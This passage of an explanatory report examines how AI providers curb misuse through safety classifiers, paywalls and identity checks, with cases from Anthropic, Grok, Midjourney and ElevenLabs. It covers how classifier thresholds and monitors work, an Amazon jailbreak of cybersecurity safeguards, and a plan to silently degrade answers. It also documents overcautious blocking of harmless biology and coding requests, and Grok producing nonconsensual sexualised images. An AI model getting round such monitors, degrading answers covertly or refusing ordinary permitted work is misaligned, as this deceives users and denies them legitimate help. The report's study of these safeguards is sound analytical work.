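Public criticism can also lead a company to withdraw a feature that nobody is known to have abused. In July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that could draw on the photographs in public Instagram accounts. Lacsina reports in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* that people asked whether they had knowingly agreed to this and whether strangers could now use their photographs as source material. Meta replied that existing privacy controls covered the feature, then paused that function less than a week after the launch without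 saying whether it would return.

Lacsina's report mentions no case of anyone using the tool to harm someone else. Bans would not have satisfied the critics anyway, because they objected to what the rules allowed any user to do. A user who has lost a feature may see little difference between Meta's decision and X's restriction of Grok, but Meta was not responding to misuse by a few people.

### Are general rules just cheaper?

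Many people suspect that providers prefer general rules because investigation is expensive. Anthropic's investigators spent ten days on GTG-1002, whereas a filter runs automatically. Henderson and Lemley's finding that rich companies had not taken abusers to court fits this suspicion, although the two scholars attribute it mainly to weak legal claims. The secrecy Klyman describes makes the suspicion harder to dismiss, because if a provider doesn't disclose how it enforces its rules, its customers can't tell whether it tried to deal with the abusers first.

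Anthropic argues that more investigation would not solve the hardest cases, because nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work with both good and bad uses. It says a classifier therefore cannot prevent all the harm without blocking some of the benefit. Investigation can also harm innocent people. Klyman warns that strict enforcement can obstruct researchers and limit beneficial uses, and AI Dungeon's players found that it can lead to strangers reading their private stories.

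The argument about intent is persuasive for toxin design, where the same work can lead to a painkiller or a poison. However, it supports checking who users are at least as strongly as it supports blocking everyone, and Anthropic itself concludes that it should offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. The argument does not support rules such as Microsoft's block on the phrase "pro choice", which had nothing to do with what the user intended.

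## How does a tighter filter come to block ordinary requests?

To block one kind of request for everyone, a provider has to distinguish it from other requests that may look similar. A safety classifier does this by scoring how likely each request is to be harmful. The provider sets a threshold score at which the service stops answering. Lowering the threshold tightens the filter because the service then also blocks requests that look only slightly suspicious.

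The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, especially in biology, so the provider can't set a threshold that separates them without mistakes. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines likewise have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. These scientists' questions can look like a poisoner's, so a threshold low enough to catch a careful poisoner will also catch many of theirs.

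### How a classifier arrives at a score

Anthropic uses a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution, to define what content a classifier should allow or block. It trains the classifier on artificial examples based on those rules. It can change what the classifier blocks by moving the threshold, or by rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built to guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe, a small formula that uses numbers the main model has already computed while producing its answer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. During training, the researchers average the sums over consecutive tokens (the word fragments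 a model processes), so that one alarming word is not enough to flag a harmless passage.

If the probe's score is high, a larger classifier that needs more computing power examines the exchange, and the system can refuse only after that check. A false alarm in the first stage uses extra computing time but doesn't block anyone, so the researchers could make that stage very sensitive. In an earlier two-stage version, the first stage passed about 10 per cent of all traffic to the second.

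The researchers chose some of their thresholds by deciding how many refusals to accept. In one experiment, they adjusted each classifier until it refused 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then paid people to attack the system. How much misuse each classifier caught therefore depended on how much ordinary traffic they were willing to block.

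### What it costs to stop one more misuse

In an invented example, 1,000 out of 1,000,000 requests are misuse. At a loose setting, the filter catches 90 per cent of the misuse and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the legitimate requests. The provider then lowers the threshold for blocking, and the two rates rise to 99 per cent and 3 per cent.

| | Loose setting | Tight setting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
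| Misuses stopped | 900 | 990 | +90 |
| Misuses missed | 100 | 10 | −90 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 4,995 | 29,970 | +24,975 |
| Misuse as a share of blocked requests | 15% | 3% | −12 points |

Moving from the loose setting to the tight one blocks about 278 more legitimate requests for each additional misuse stopped (24,975 divided by 90). The filter blocks between five and six legitimate requests per misuse stopped at the loose setting, and an average of about 30 at the tight setting. A provider that looked only at that average would badly underestimate how many legitimate requests the tightening blocks for each additional misuse it stops.

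Whether 278 wrongly blocked requests is too many depends on how much harm the misuse could do. If each one wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, tightening the filter is worthwhile when preventing an average misuse is worth more than $278. Preventing help with a biological weapon easily meets that threshold, while preventing a rude limerick is unlikely to. The number of legitimate requests blocked per extra misuse stopped also rises as misuse becomes rarer. If only 10 of the million requests were misuse and the filter's rates stayed the same, tightening it would block about 27,800 more legitimate requests for each extra misuse stopped.

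The example counts requests rather than people, which may make the loose filter look better than it is. An abuser whose request fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once at the loose setting and about a 10 per cent chance at the tight one. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that recognises one version of a request will probably recognise a similar one. Even so, a provider worried about one determined person has a stronger reason to tighten the filter than the table would indicate.

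A provider can also improve the classifier so that the scores overlap less. Cunningham and colleagues compared an older system, which examined requests and answers separately, with a newer one that examined them together. Both refused 0.1 per cent of WildChat. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 queries and 2 in the newer one in 226,000, about half the rate. Two is too few for a precise rate, but the result suggests that a filter can become harder to beat without blocking more people.

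The filters also came to affect fewer ordinary requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reported that the first version of Anthropic's filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from its chat service, or about 19 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 per cent of it. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attacker found a single method that drew detailed answers to all the target questions. Both studies were by Anthropic's own researchers, and the filters covered only the most dangerous weapons.

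### The wide margin around Fable 5

Anthropic's earlier filters blocked a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. When the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately blocked far more. In the launch announcement, it said it had dropped the narrower approach because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

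Anthropic set the biology limits in anticipation of misuse, based on tests of what the model could do. In one test, Anthropic's models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions. Models of this class did better than software built specially for proteins, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This skill could help gene therapists, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

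Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models concludes that Mythos 5 could not replace the few leading specialists a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, but Anthropic considered this judgement much less clear than it had been for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team's work. Some of the trials were small, including one that compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet.

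Anthropic therefore sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It wrote in the system card that it had prioritized the classifiers' robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and would work on their precision later.

The company drew the boundary differently in cybersecurity, where it did not want to block everything. After the launch, Anthropic published four categories of use:

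- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, all of which the classifier should block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic expected to block these until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests, but still blocked a large fraction as its safety margin.
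- Benign uses, such as debugging and secure coding, which the classifier should allow.

A penetration tester whose client has given written permission is doing legitimate work, but Anthropic blocks the tester's request on purpose. In documentation for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". The tester's blocked request doesn't count as a false positive under that definition, so the false positive rate would understate how much legitimate work the filter stops.

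The safety margin also limits the damage when someone finds a way past the classifier. Anthropic argues that many such bypasses are narrow and expose only requests just inside the blocked area, which are probably harmless anyway. A wide margin gives the company more room for error, but it also blocks harmless users' requests, even when no one is attacking the filter.

Telling users about a block may also push a provider towards a wider margin. Anthropic at first planned to weaken Fable 5's answers on one subject, the development of advanced language models, without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the passage describing this plan on his blog and thought it was the first time the company had announced such silent interventions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the backlash from researchers.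 By the evening after the launch, Anthropic had agreed to switch these users openly to Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard has to cover more than a hidden one because attackers can probe it more easily, according to Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, a rewrite of a Fast Company report. This is plausible, since attackers can learn something about where the threshold lies from every visible block. But a hidden safeguard leaves innocent users with worse answers and no way to find out why, so they don't know to rephrase a question or complain about a mistake.

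### How often Fable 5 fell back

Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Developments Today attributes a figure of about 0.05 per cent of queries to the company. The two figures could both be right, because one session can contain many queries.

If 5 per cent of sessions had a fallback, and each of those sessions had exactly one blocked query, sessions would need to average about 100 queries for blocked queries to make up 0.05 per cent of the total. That would be a very long chat, though a programming tool can send many requests while it works on one task. If only 1 per cent of sessions had a fallback, which is also "less than 5%", an average of 20 queries per session would be enough.

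The smaller figure may also be a mix-up, because it matches the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported in January for a much narrower filter, but nothing confirms that anyone confused the two. Willison recorded a third launch figure, 0.03 per cent of traffic, which was Anthropic's estimate for the original hidden safeguard on AI development alone. The session figure is the safest of the three to use for Fable 5 as a whole, because Anthropic published it directly and it covers all the visible safeguards.

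Counting blocked queries can also understate the effect on a user, because one blocked query can lead to many weaker answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation that falls back to the weaker model stays there until the user switches back. The question that triggered the filter may then trigger it again if it is still in the conversation.

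An average over all sessions also includes the many people who never asked about biology or security. Outside testers found much higher rates when they asked about science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected several results from June:

- Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, recorded fallbacks on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions.
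- Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of them.
- Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93 to 56 per cent when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

These tests contain far more advanced science than ordinary use does, so they don't contradict Anthropic's figure. An independent tester, seconds0, tried simpler questions. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The classifier blocked no questions in mathematics or philosophy, but it blocked every high-school biology question and only 73 per cent of those on virology, so its blocks are a poor guide to how dangerous a question is. The percentages for single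 subjects rest on few questions, and the tester warned that Anthropic could change the classifier at any time.

The individual complaints fit this pattern. Understanding AI reports asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" and being switched to the weaker model, though Fable 5 answered the question normally soon afterwards. Developments Today mentions users who had trouble with RNA data from sheep, a résumé and even a shopping list. These are anecdotes, and people are more likely to post about a ridiculous block than about a normal answer. Fortune (2026) noted that another early user, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, praised the model's performance without focusing on the restrictions.

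### The bypass that Amazon reported

In June, Amazon researchers reported that they had got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. This jailbreak led to the export controls and the suspension of Fable 5.

Anthropic did not think the bypass was dangerous. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic described the behaviour as a borderline case that Fable 5 blocked only out of caution. It had shared the report with Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who thought the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's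 Fable* (2026).

Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. The company said that by the time Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also admitted that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

it-daily's *False Positives* reported that programmers had problems with ordinary work in C, C++ and Rust. Words such as "security", "unsafe" and "hook" in a prompt or a project file could lead to a block or a fallback. "Unsafe" is a standard keyword in Rust, so a programmer can't simply avoid it. A filter that reacts to such words can block code because of the words in it, much as AI Dungeon's filter penalised players for mentioning an 8-year-old laptop.

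Rentier Digital, a personal blog, describes a test by a project called BridgeMind, whose debugging score for Fable 5 fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after the relaunch. Nine of the 12 tasks went to Opus 4.8 and counted as zero, so the drop doesn't mean that Fable 5 had become worse at debugging. Twelve tasks are too few to reliably estimate how often requests fall back to Opus 4.8, but the result supports Anthropic's admission that debugging was affected.

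The public evidence suggests that programmers got little extra safety in exchange for having ordinary requests blocked. After the dispute, Anthropic drafted a scale for rating bypasses, with the lowest rating for those that give attackers nothing beyond their existing tools. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon bypass would probably get that rating. The company had an interest in making the incident look minor, but outsiders with the report could check its claim that weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic also had a reason to tighten the filter regardless of how dangerous this bypass was, since its model was offline and it was working with the government to restore access.

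### What the August retraining changed

Anthropic loosened the biology filter two months after the launch. Experts inside and outside the company commented on new rules that described harmless uses in detail, and Anthropic then retrained the classifier. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85 per cent in its own testing.

An 85 per cent fall in fallbacks means that about 15 remain for every 100 before, not that the classifier became 85 per cent more accurate. In the invented example, moving from the tight setting back to the loose one cuts blocked requests by 81 per cent without improving the classifier, and it lets 90 more misuses through.

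Outsiders would need the miss rate, the share of harmful requests that the filter fails to stop, to tell whether the classifier improved or just had its threshold loosened. Anthropic's August post doesn't give this rate for the old classifier or the new one. It says the company verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and research with both good and bad uses, but "generally" could cover a wide range of results. The retraining and the detailed new rules make a real improvement likely, but the published figure isn't enough to confirm it.

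Anthropic has published more about harmful requests that the filter misses in cybersecurity. It reported in its launch announcement that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known bypass techniques. In more than 1,000 hours, participants in an external bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, found no bypass that worked across a range of harmful tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. These results are useful evidence of how hard the filter was to beat, but they come from tests, so they do not show how much misuse gets through in everyday use.

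### Do filters only get tighter?

Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity filter less than three weeks after the government acted, but took about two months to loosen the biology filter. One case can't establish a rule, but the difference in speed is easy to explain. A company can tighten a filter quickly if it accepts wrongly blocking more ordinary requests. To loosen one without letting more misuse through, it needs a better classifier and time to test it.

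Filters on later models have also moved in both directions. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 falls back to another model on cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 does, and Anthropic lets users scan source code for vulnerabilities with it. Opus 5 doesn't fall back on biology questions at all. Its successor, Opus 5.5, does fall back on them, because Anthropic judged it more capable in biology and gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's. A virologist who upgrades to Opus 5.5 may therefore still get answers from Opus 5, losing nothing but missing the improvement that other customers get.

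In September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 had a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, but produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. If the company is right, it more than reversed the increase in false positives that it had acknowledged on 30 June. But Anthropic doesn't count harmless requests that it blocks on purpose as false positives, and a wider margin means that it blocks more of them on purpose. The filter could therefore block a programmer just as often as before, even though the official number of false positives had fallen.

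## Why do providers end free and anonymous access, and does it stop abuse?

Providers can also restrict a service by ending free or anonymous use, usually by requiring a paid subscription. They then choose who may use the service and don't have to examine requests to decide, for example, whether a question about snake venom is suspicious.

Requiring payment could reduce abuse in several ways. Each new account costs money, so a banned user has to pay to come back. A card payment also leaves a record that may help investigators identify the person behind an account. Finally, most people would rather do without a feature than pay for it, so fewer people could abuse it.

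The price matters most to abusers whom the provider keeps catching, because they must pay again after each ban. From 9 January 2026, Grok's users needed a subscription to X to use its image tools. One subscriber whom Nolan interviewed said it cost $8 a month. At that price, an abuser whom X banned every week would have spent about $35 a month on new subscriptions, while one whom X never caught would have paid $8 a month for as many images as the plan allowed.

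Ending free access may also raise the share of abusers among the remaining users. Suppose a free service has 100,000 users, including 1,000 abusers, and 5 per cent of the ordinary users and 20 per cent of the abusers are willing to pay. A paywall then leaves 4,950 ordinary users and 200 abusers. The number of abusers falls by 80 per cent, but their share rises from 1 per cent to almost 4 per cent, and 94,050 ordinary users lose access. If most abusers were bored people who would never pay, the paywall would work much better. The result depends on why people abuse the service, which providers rarely know.

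### Midjourney's free trials

Midjourney stopped offering free trials in March 2023, while people were sharing realistic fakes of Donald Trump under arrest and Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket. Its founder, David Holz, blamed "extraordinary demand and trial abuse". The Washington Post's report suggested he meant the fakes, according to Gizmodo's *Midjourney Shuts Down Free Trial Access Amid Deepfake Bonanza*.

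Holz told Gizmodo that this was a misunderstanding. Huge numbers of people had been opening throwaway accounts to get free images, just as Midjourney was running short of the chips that generate them, and the service was failing for paying customers. He told The Verge that a viral how-to video in China had probably caused the surge. Midjourney briefly brought the trials back and required an active email address, but people still took more than one trial, so it ended the trials again.

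Holz's explanation fits what Midjourney did, though he had a reason to play down the fakes. Requiring an email address makes sense as a way to keep people from taking a second free trial, but it would be an odd way to stop political forgeries. He also implied that the recent fakes came from version 5 of the model, which only paying users could use, while trial users had version 4. The Decoder's *Midjourney ends free image creation, but finally comes to the web* also reported that the restriction had nothing to do with the fakes.

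The "abuse" in this case was freeloading. Charging $10 a month for each account is a good remedy for that, because opening extra accounts no longer saves money. Charging did not stop paying users from making deceptive pictures, and Midjourney used a filter against at least some of those. Gizmodo reported that the company had recently banned the word "arrested" from prompts.

### ElevenLabs and cloned voices

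ElevenLabs, a speech software company, introduced payment in response to harmful use. In January 2023, 4chan users were copying celebrities' voices with its Voice Lab tool, which needed only a one-minute recording. They made the actress Emma Watson appear to read from *Mein Kampf* and President Joe Biden appear to announce that he was sending troops to Ukraine, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023) reported another clip, in which Bill Gates appeared to claim that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS.

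ElevenLabs considered asking for payment details, requiring full identification, or checking every voice-cloning request by hand, according to a Vice article in the AI Incident Database. It chose to limit cloning to paying customers. This was probably the easiest option, since it needed no staff to review recordings and brought in revenue. Free users could still turn text into speech with ready-made voices.

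ElevenLabs said that the malicious clips came from "free anonymous accounts", so the paywall at least targeted the right accounts. But the company also said it had always been able to trace any clip to the user who made it. Requiring payment could still help identify people, because tracing a clip to an account doesn't reveal who owns the account, and a card may. ElevenLabs admitted that the change "won't always prevent abuse", but expected users to think twice before sharing improper clips if they were less anonymous.

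That is plausible for people who clone voices as a joke. Fraudsters are harder to deter, because they can treat a subscription as a business expense and may pay with somebody else's card. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, found that cybercriminals were discussing voice cloning on a forum as early as 2015, long before ElevenLabs offered it free.

The price remained low. In 2024 a journalist paid $22 for a mid-tier plan and cloned his own voice from a little over ten minutes of recordings, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*. None of these reports gives the number of harmful clips before and after the paywall, so they can't show how much difference it made.

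### How many of Grok's images were sexualised?

Grok is a better test because several groups counted its images. The chatbot gained an image-editing button just before Christmas 2025, according to an AFP report carried by Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* counted more than 4.4 million Grok images from then until 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

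The tool was free, and Grok posted the results publicly on X. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, said this combination made the abuse so easy, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

Over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, Genevieve Oh counted 6,700 pictures an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed somebody. The Star's version of Bloomberg's report doesn't explain how she classified them.

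Oh also found that the other five leading sites for such pictures averaged 79 an hour. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats this as the total for all five, which would mean Grok made about 85 times as many as the five combined. If 79 was the average for each site, Grok made about 17 times as many.

Oh's 85 per cent was the highest of several estimates of how much of Grok's output was sexualised. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gave 53 per cent for people in minimal attire in the last week of December. Two later estimates also fell below Oh's:

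- The New York Times estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. That is an average of about 8,300 an hour.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated 65 per cent, or about 3 million images between 29 December and 9 January. That is about 11,400 an hour.

The estimates differ partly because the groups counted different things. The New York Times counted only women and chose a conservative estimate, while the Center also included men and children. AI Forensics used a category that could include an innocent beach photograph. The Center extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images, so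 this estimate is much less certain than the total.

A sexualised picture isn't necessarily misuse, because some people ask for pictures of themselves or of imaginary people. But AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 95 per cent of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else's post, so it's unlikely that most users were editing their own photographs, though many of the replies may have been harmless.

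These counts are still of pictures, not people, but they show that sexualised images made up a large part of what users were creating. A filter would therefore probably have blocked few innocent requests for each abusive one. If misuse had made up 41 per cent of requests, more than 99 per cent of those blocked by the loose filter in the earlier invented example would have been misuse.

That figure is too high because it treats every sexualised picture as misuse, and a real filter might have made more mistakes. Even so, xAI had an unusually strong case for filtering requests before considering a paywall. The paywall cut off everyone who wouldn't pay, including people who only wanted to brighten a landscape.

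### The paywall of 9 January

X's paywall had gaps from the start. It applied to requests to the Grok account on X, but the standalone Grok app still made pictures for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Tech Brew reported that people who had not paid could still generate images even on X itself. An abuser could therefore avoid paying or leaving a card number by using a different part of the service.

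Paying users could still generate the same pictures. heise online's *Scandal over sexualized deepfakes* put the price at 9.44 euros a month and noted that X could at least identify these users. Henry Ajder, a British deepfake expert, told Nolan that this argument was unconvincing because people can easily give false information or use temporary payment methods. He added that tracing someone helps only after they have made the picture.

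Users had altered photographs of Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children. She told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. X sold verification as part of its subscription, so some of her abusers were probably already paying. This is one victim's account, not a measure of how many abusers paid, but Midjourney had the same problem with its version 5 users.

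A payment record also doesn't stop abuse unless someone acts on it. A 23-year-old student, whom The Star calls Maddie, woke on New Year's Day to find that two strangers had used Grok to undress her in a photograph. She and her friends reported the images and got no answer. When she reported a different post by one of the two, X found no violation of its rules. The requests to Grok were public, so X already knew which accounts had made them. Musk had promised that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, but Maddie's pictures were still online when Bloomberg published its report.

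The British government objected to the principle of the change as well as its gaps. A spokesperson for Downing Street, the prime minister's office, called it "insulting" to victims and said it turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also objected. "Paid subscription or non-paid subscription. We don't want to see such images," he said, according to The Guardian Nigeria. He wanted platforms to design their systems so that nobody could generate illegal pictures.

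The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* makes the best case for the paywall. It acknowledges the outrage at turning harm into something people could buy, but argues that payment also offers a way to track offenders. That could help the police in countries where making such images is a crime, but X would have to keep accurate records and hand them over, and the police would have to pursue a large number of cases.

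### The filter of 14 January and later tests

X in effect accepted that payment was not enough to stop abuse when, five days after the paywall, it announced a filter on revealing clothing that also covered premium subscribers (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026).

AI Forensics then updated its count and found that the share of the Grok account's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. The paywall had been in place for several days by then, but it probably doesn't explain most of the fall. Charging for images would reduce their number, but it would change the sexualised share only if free users asked for such images much more often than subscribers did. AI Forensics concluded that X had added some safeguards, and X may well have switched on its filter before announcing it.

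But the update found that people could still use Grok's own website and app to make images far more explicit than those on X. Desmarais (2026) reported a think tank's finding that an overwhelming majority of the user-made Grok content in a mid-January analysis showed nudity or sexual activity. That share doesn't establish how many of the people shown were real or had consented, but the restrictions had clearly not ended Grok's use for sexual images.

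For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised pictures of people and warned it that those people did not consent. The reporters, six men and three women, used clothed photographs of themselves, according to dev.ua. In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok met 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, reporters had warned it that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the pictures would be used to humiliate the person.

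Grok complied with 45 of the 55 requests, too many to dismiss as rare failures. But journalists designed the requests as a test, so the results don't measure how often Grok complied with ordinary users. The round also began on the day X announced the filter, so some requests may have been made before the change was complete. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Reuters also found the public Grok account was no longer producing images in such large numbers.

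The restrictions therefore worked best where everybody could see the results. They reduced one serious harm, fakes that appear under a woman's own post and reach the people who know her. They did much less about pictures that people made in private and could then post anywhere.

International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. The pictures may be old, so this is better evidence of poor removal than of a filter that had stopped working.

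### What the investigations have decided

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January. Three days later it called the new filter "a welcome development" but continued the investigation. In February it concluded that it could not investigate pictures people made with the standalone Grok tool. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X* explains that British law covers a chatbot only in certain cases, for example if its users can share their output with each other. The part of Grok that stayed free on 9 January was therefore also largely outside Ofcom's jurisdiction.

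Ofcom planned its own tests of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties over illegal content. Ofcom reports that X has corrected a fault that let some accounts see pornography without proving their age, but says the fault was not directly related to the Grok reports. As of that update, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding on whether X broke the law, though it aims to publish another update before the end of 2026. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10 per cent of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue.

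The European Commission had not announced a decision by early December either. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its main law on large online platforms. She found that X's three annual risk reports under that law never mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She also cites internal documents that supposedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, xAI had very few people to build a filter or follow up on payment records.

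California's attorney general and Britain's data protection regulator opened their own investigations, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) and Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

EU lawmakers acted before the Commission reached a decision. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that undress people without their consent. AFP attributes the ban to the Grok scandal. Companies may not sell or operate such systems in the EU, whether or not users pay. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when existing ones remain unenforced.

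### What the customer buys

Requiring payment worked best against Midjourney's freeloaders, whose only aim was to avoid paying. It probably also discourages people who would make one cruel picture because it is free and everyone else is doing it, but neither ElevenLabs nor X published figures showing how many people stopped for that reason. A paywall at best makes a determined abuser more likely to be caught, and only if the abuser gives real payment details and the provider investigates.

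A paywall also creates a bad incentive, because the provider earns money from any abuser who pays to continue. X invited users who had lost access to "subscribe to unlock these features", which from 9 to 14 January still included undressing strangers. St. Clair called it "a money grab". There is no public figure for how many people subscribed in those five days, so outsiders can't tell whether the paywall made much money.

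ElevenLabs had a better argument for charging than X did, because voice cloning has an obvious market in film dubbing and audiobooks, and its customers could use the tool lawfully every day. X could have made a similar argument for its image editor if it had blocked sexualised edits first and charged for the rest. Instead it charged first, and it kept the paywall after it began filtering those edits. According to TechSpot, the announcement that ended the bikini edits also confirmed that only paid subscribers could create or edit images through the Grok account. Someone who wanted to remove a stranger from the background of a holiday photograph still had to subscribe.

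## What does identity verification change, and for whom?

A paying subscriber provides a card number, which may belong to somebody else. Identity verification requires users to prove who they are. OpenAI began requiring it for some developers in April 2025, and Anthropic began asking some Claude users for it a year later.

### How a check works

Claude users who have to verify their identity deal mainly with Persona, a San Francisco company that runs such checks for other businesses. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user needs a physical photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and a phone with a camera. The user photographs the ID and may have to take a live selfie.

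The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* explains that Persona's system converts the selfie into a facial geometry template, a set of measurements of the face, and compares it with the document. The system also uses liveness detection to test whether a real person is in front of the camera. Without this test, a thief could hold up a picture of the passport's owner.

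Persona keeps the images of the document and the face. Anthropic decides how long Persona may keep them, but its help page doesn't list a time limit. Anthropic can open the records when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal, though it says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems.

Identity verification lets a provider ban a person, not only an account. The provider can refuse anyone who applies with a document or face it has already linked to a banned account. To do this, the provider or its contractor has to keep something that identifies the person, such as the document number or face template.

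Identity verification also makes large groups of fake accounts harder to run. If a provider checked every account, someone who wanted 5,000 accounts would need 5,000 documents, and 5,000 matching faces if the provider also asked for selfies. Anthropic checks only some accounts, so someone running fake ones needs documents only for those it checks.

Even a perfect check shows only who someone is, so a genuine passport would not have told Anthropic what the venom researcher intended.

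### OpenAI's check on developers

When OpenAI introduced its identity check, one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and the company warned that some organisations would not be eligible, according to Dataconomy's *No ID, no AI* (2025). Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reported that OpenAI had recently said it would remove accounts in China and North Korea that it suspected of surveillance and influence operations.

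The 90-day rule slowed people who opened accounts in bulk, but one document could still verify four or five organisations in a year. OpenAI has since replaced it with a limit of one account or organisation per person, and warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access. The current help page no longer mentions the small minority of developers OpenAI originally blamed. OpenAI may now also ask a business for its registration number, its tax identifier and proof that the applicant can act for it.

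Some developers objected immediately. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on the company's forum, pointed out that the 90-day rule did not account for how many organisations a person administered. A consultant who sets up accounts for several clients would have had the same problem as someone opening fake ones.

Others passed the document check and still didn't get in. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, another forum user compared the experience to showing a valid driving licence at McDonald's and being refused a Big Mac, with no reason given and no second try. We can't tell from one angry post how often this happens, but OpenAI's current page confirms that staff can't manually override a result and that the company won't give further details of a decision. Whether an applicant can retry or appeal depends on the product.

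A refused developer keeps whatever access they already had, so a refusal does less damage than a ban. It can still hurt a small company whose competitors are building products on a model it can't use.

### Whom does Anthropic ask?

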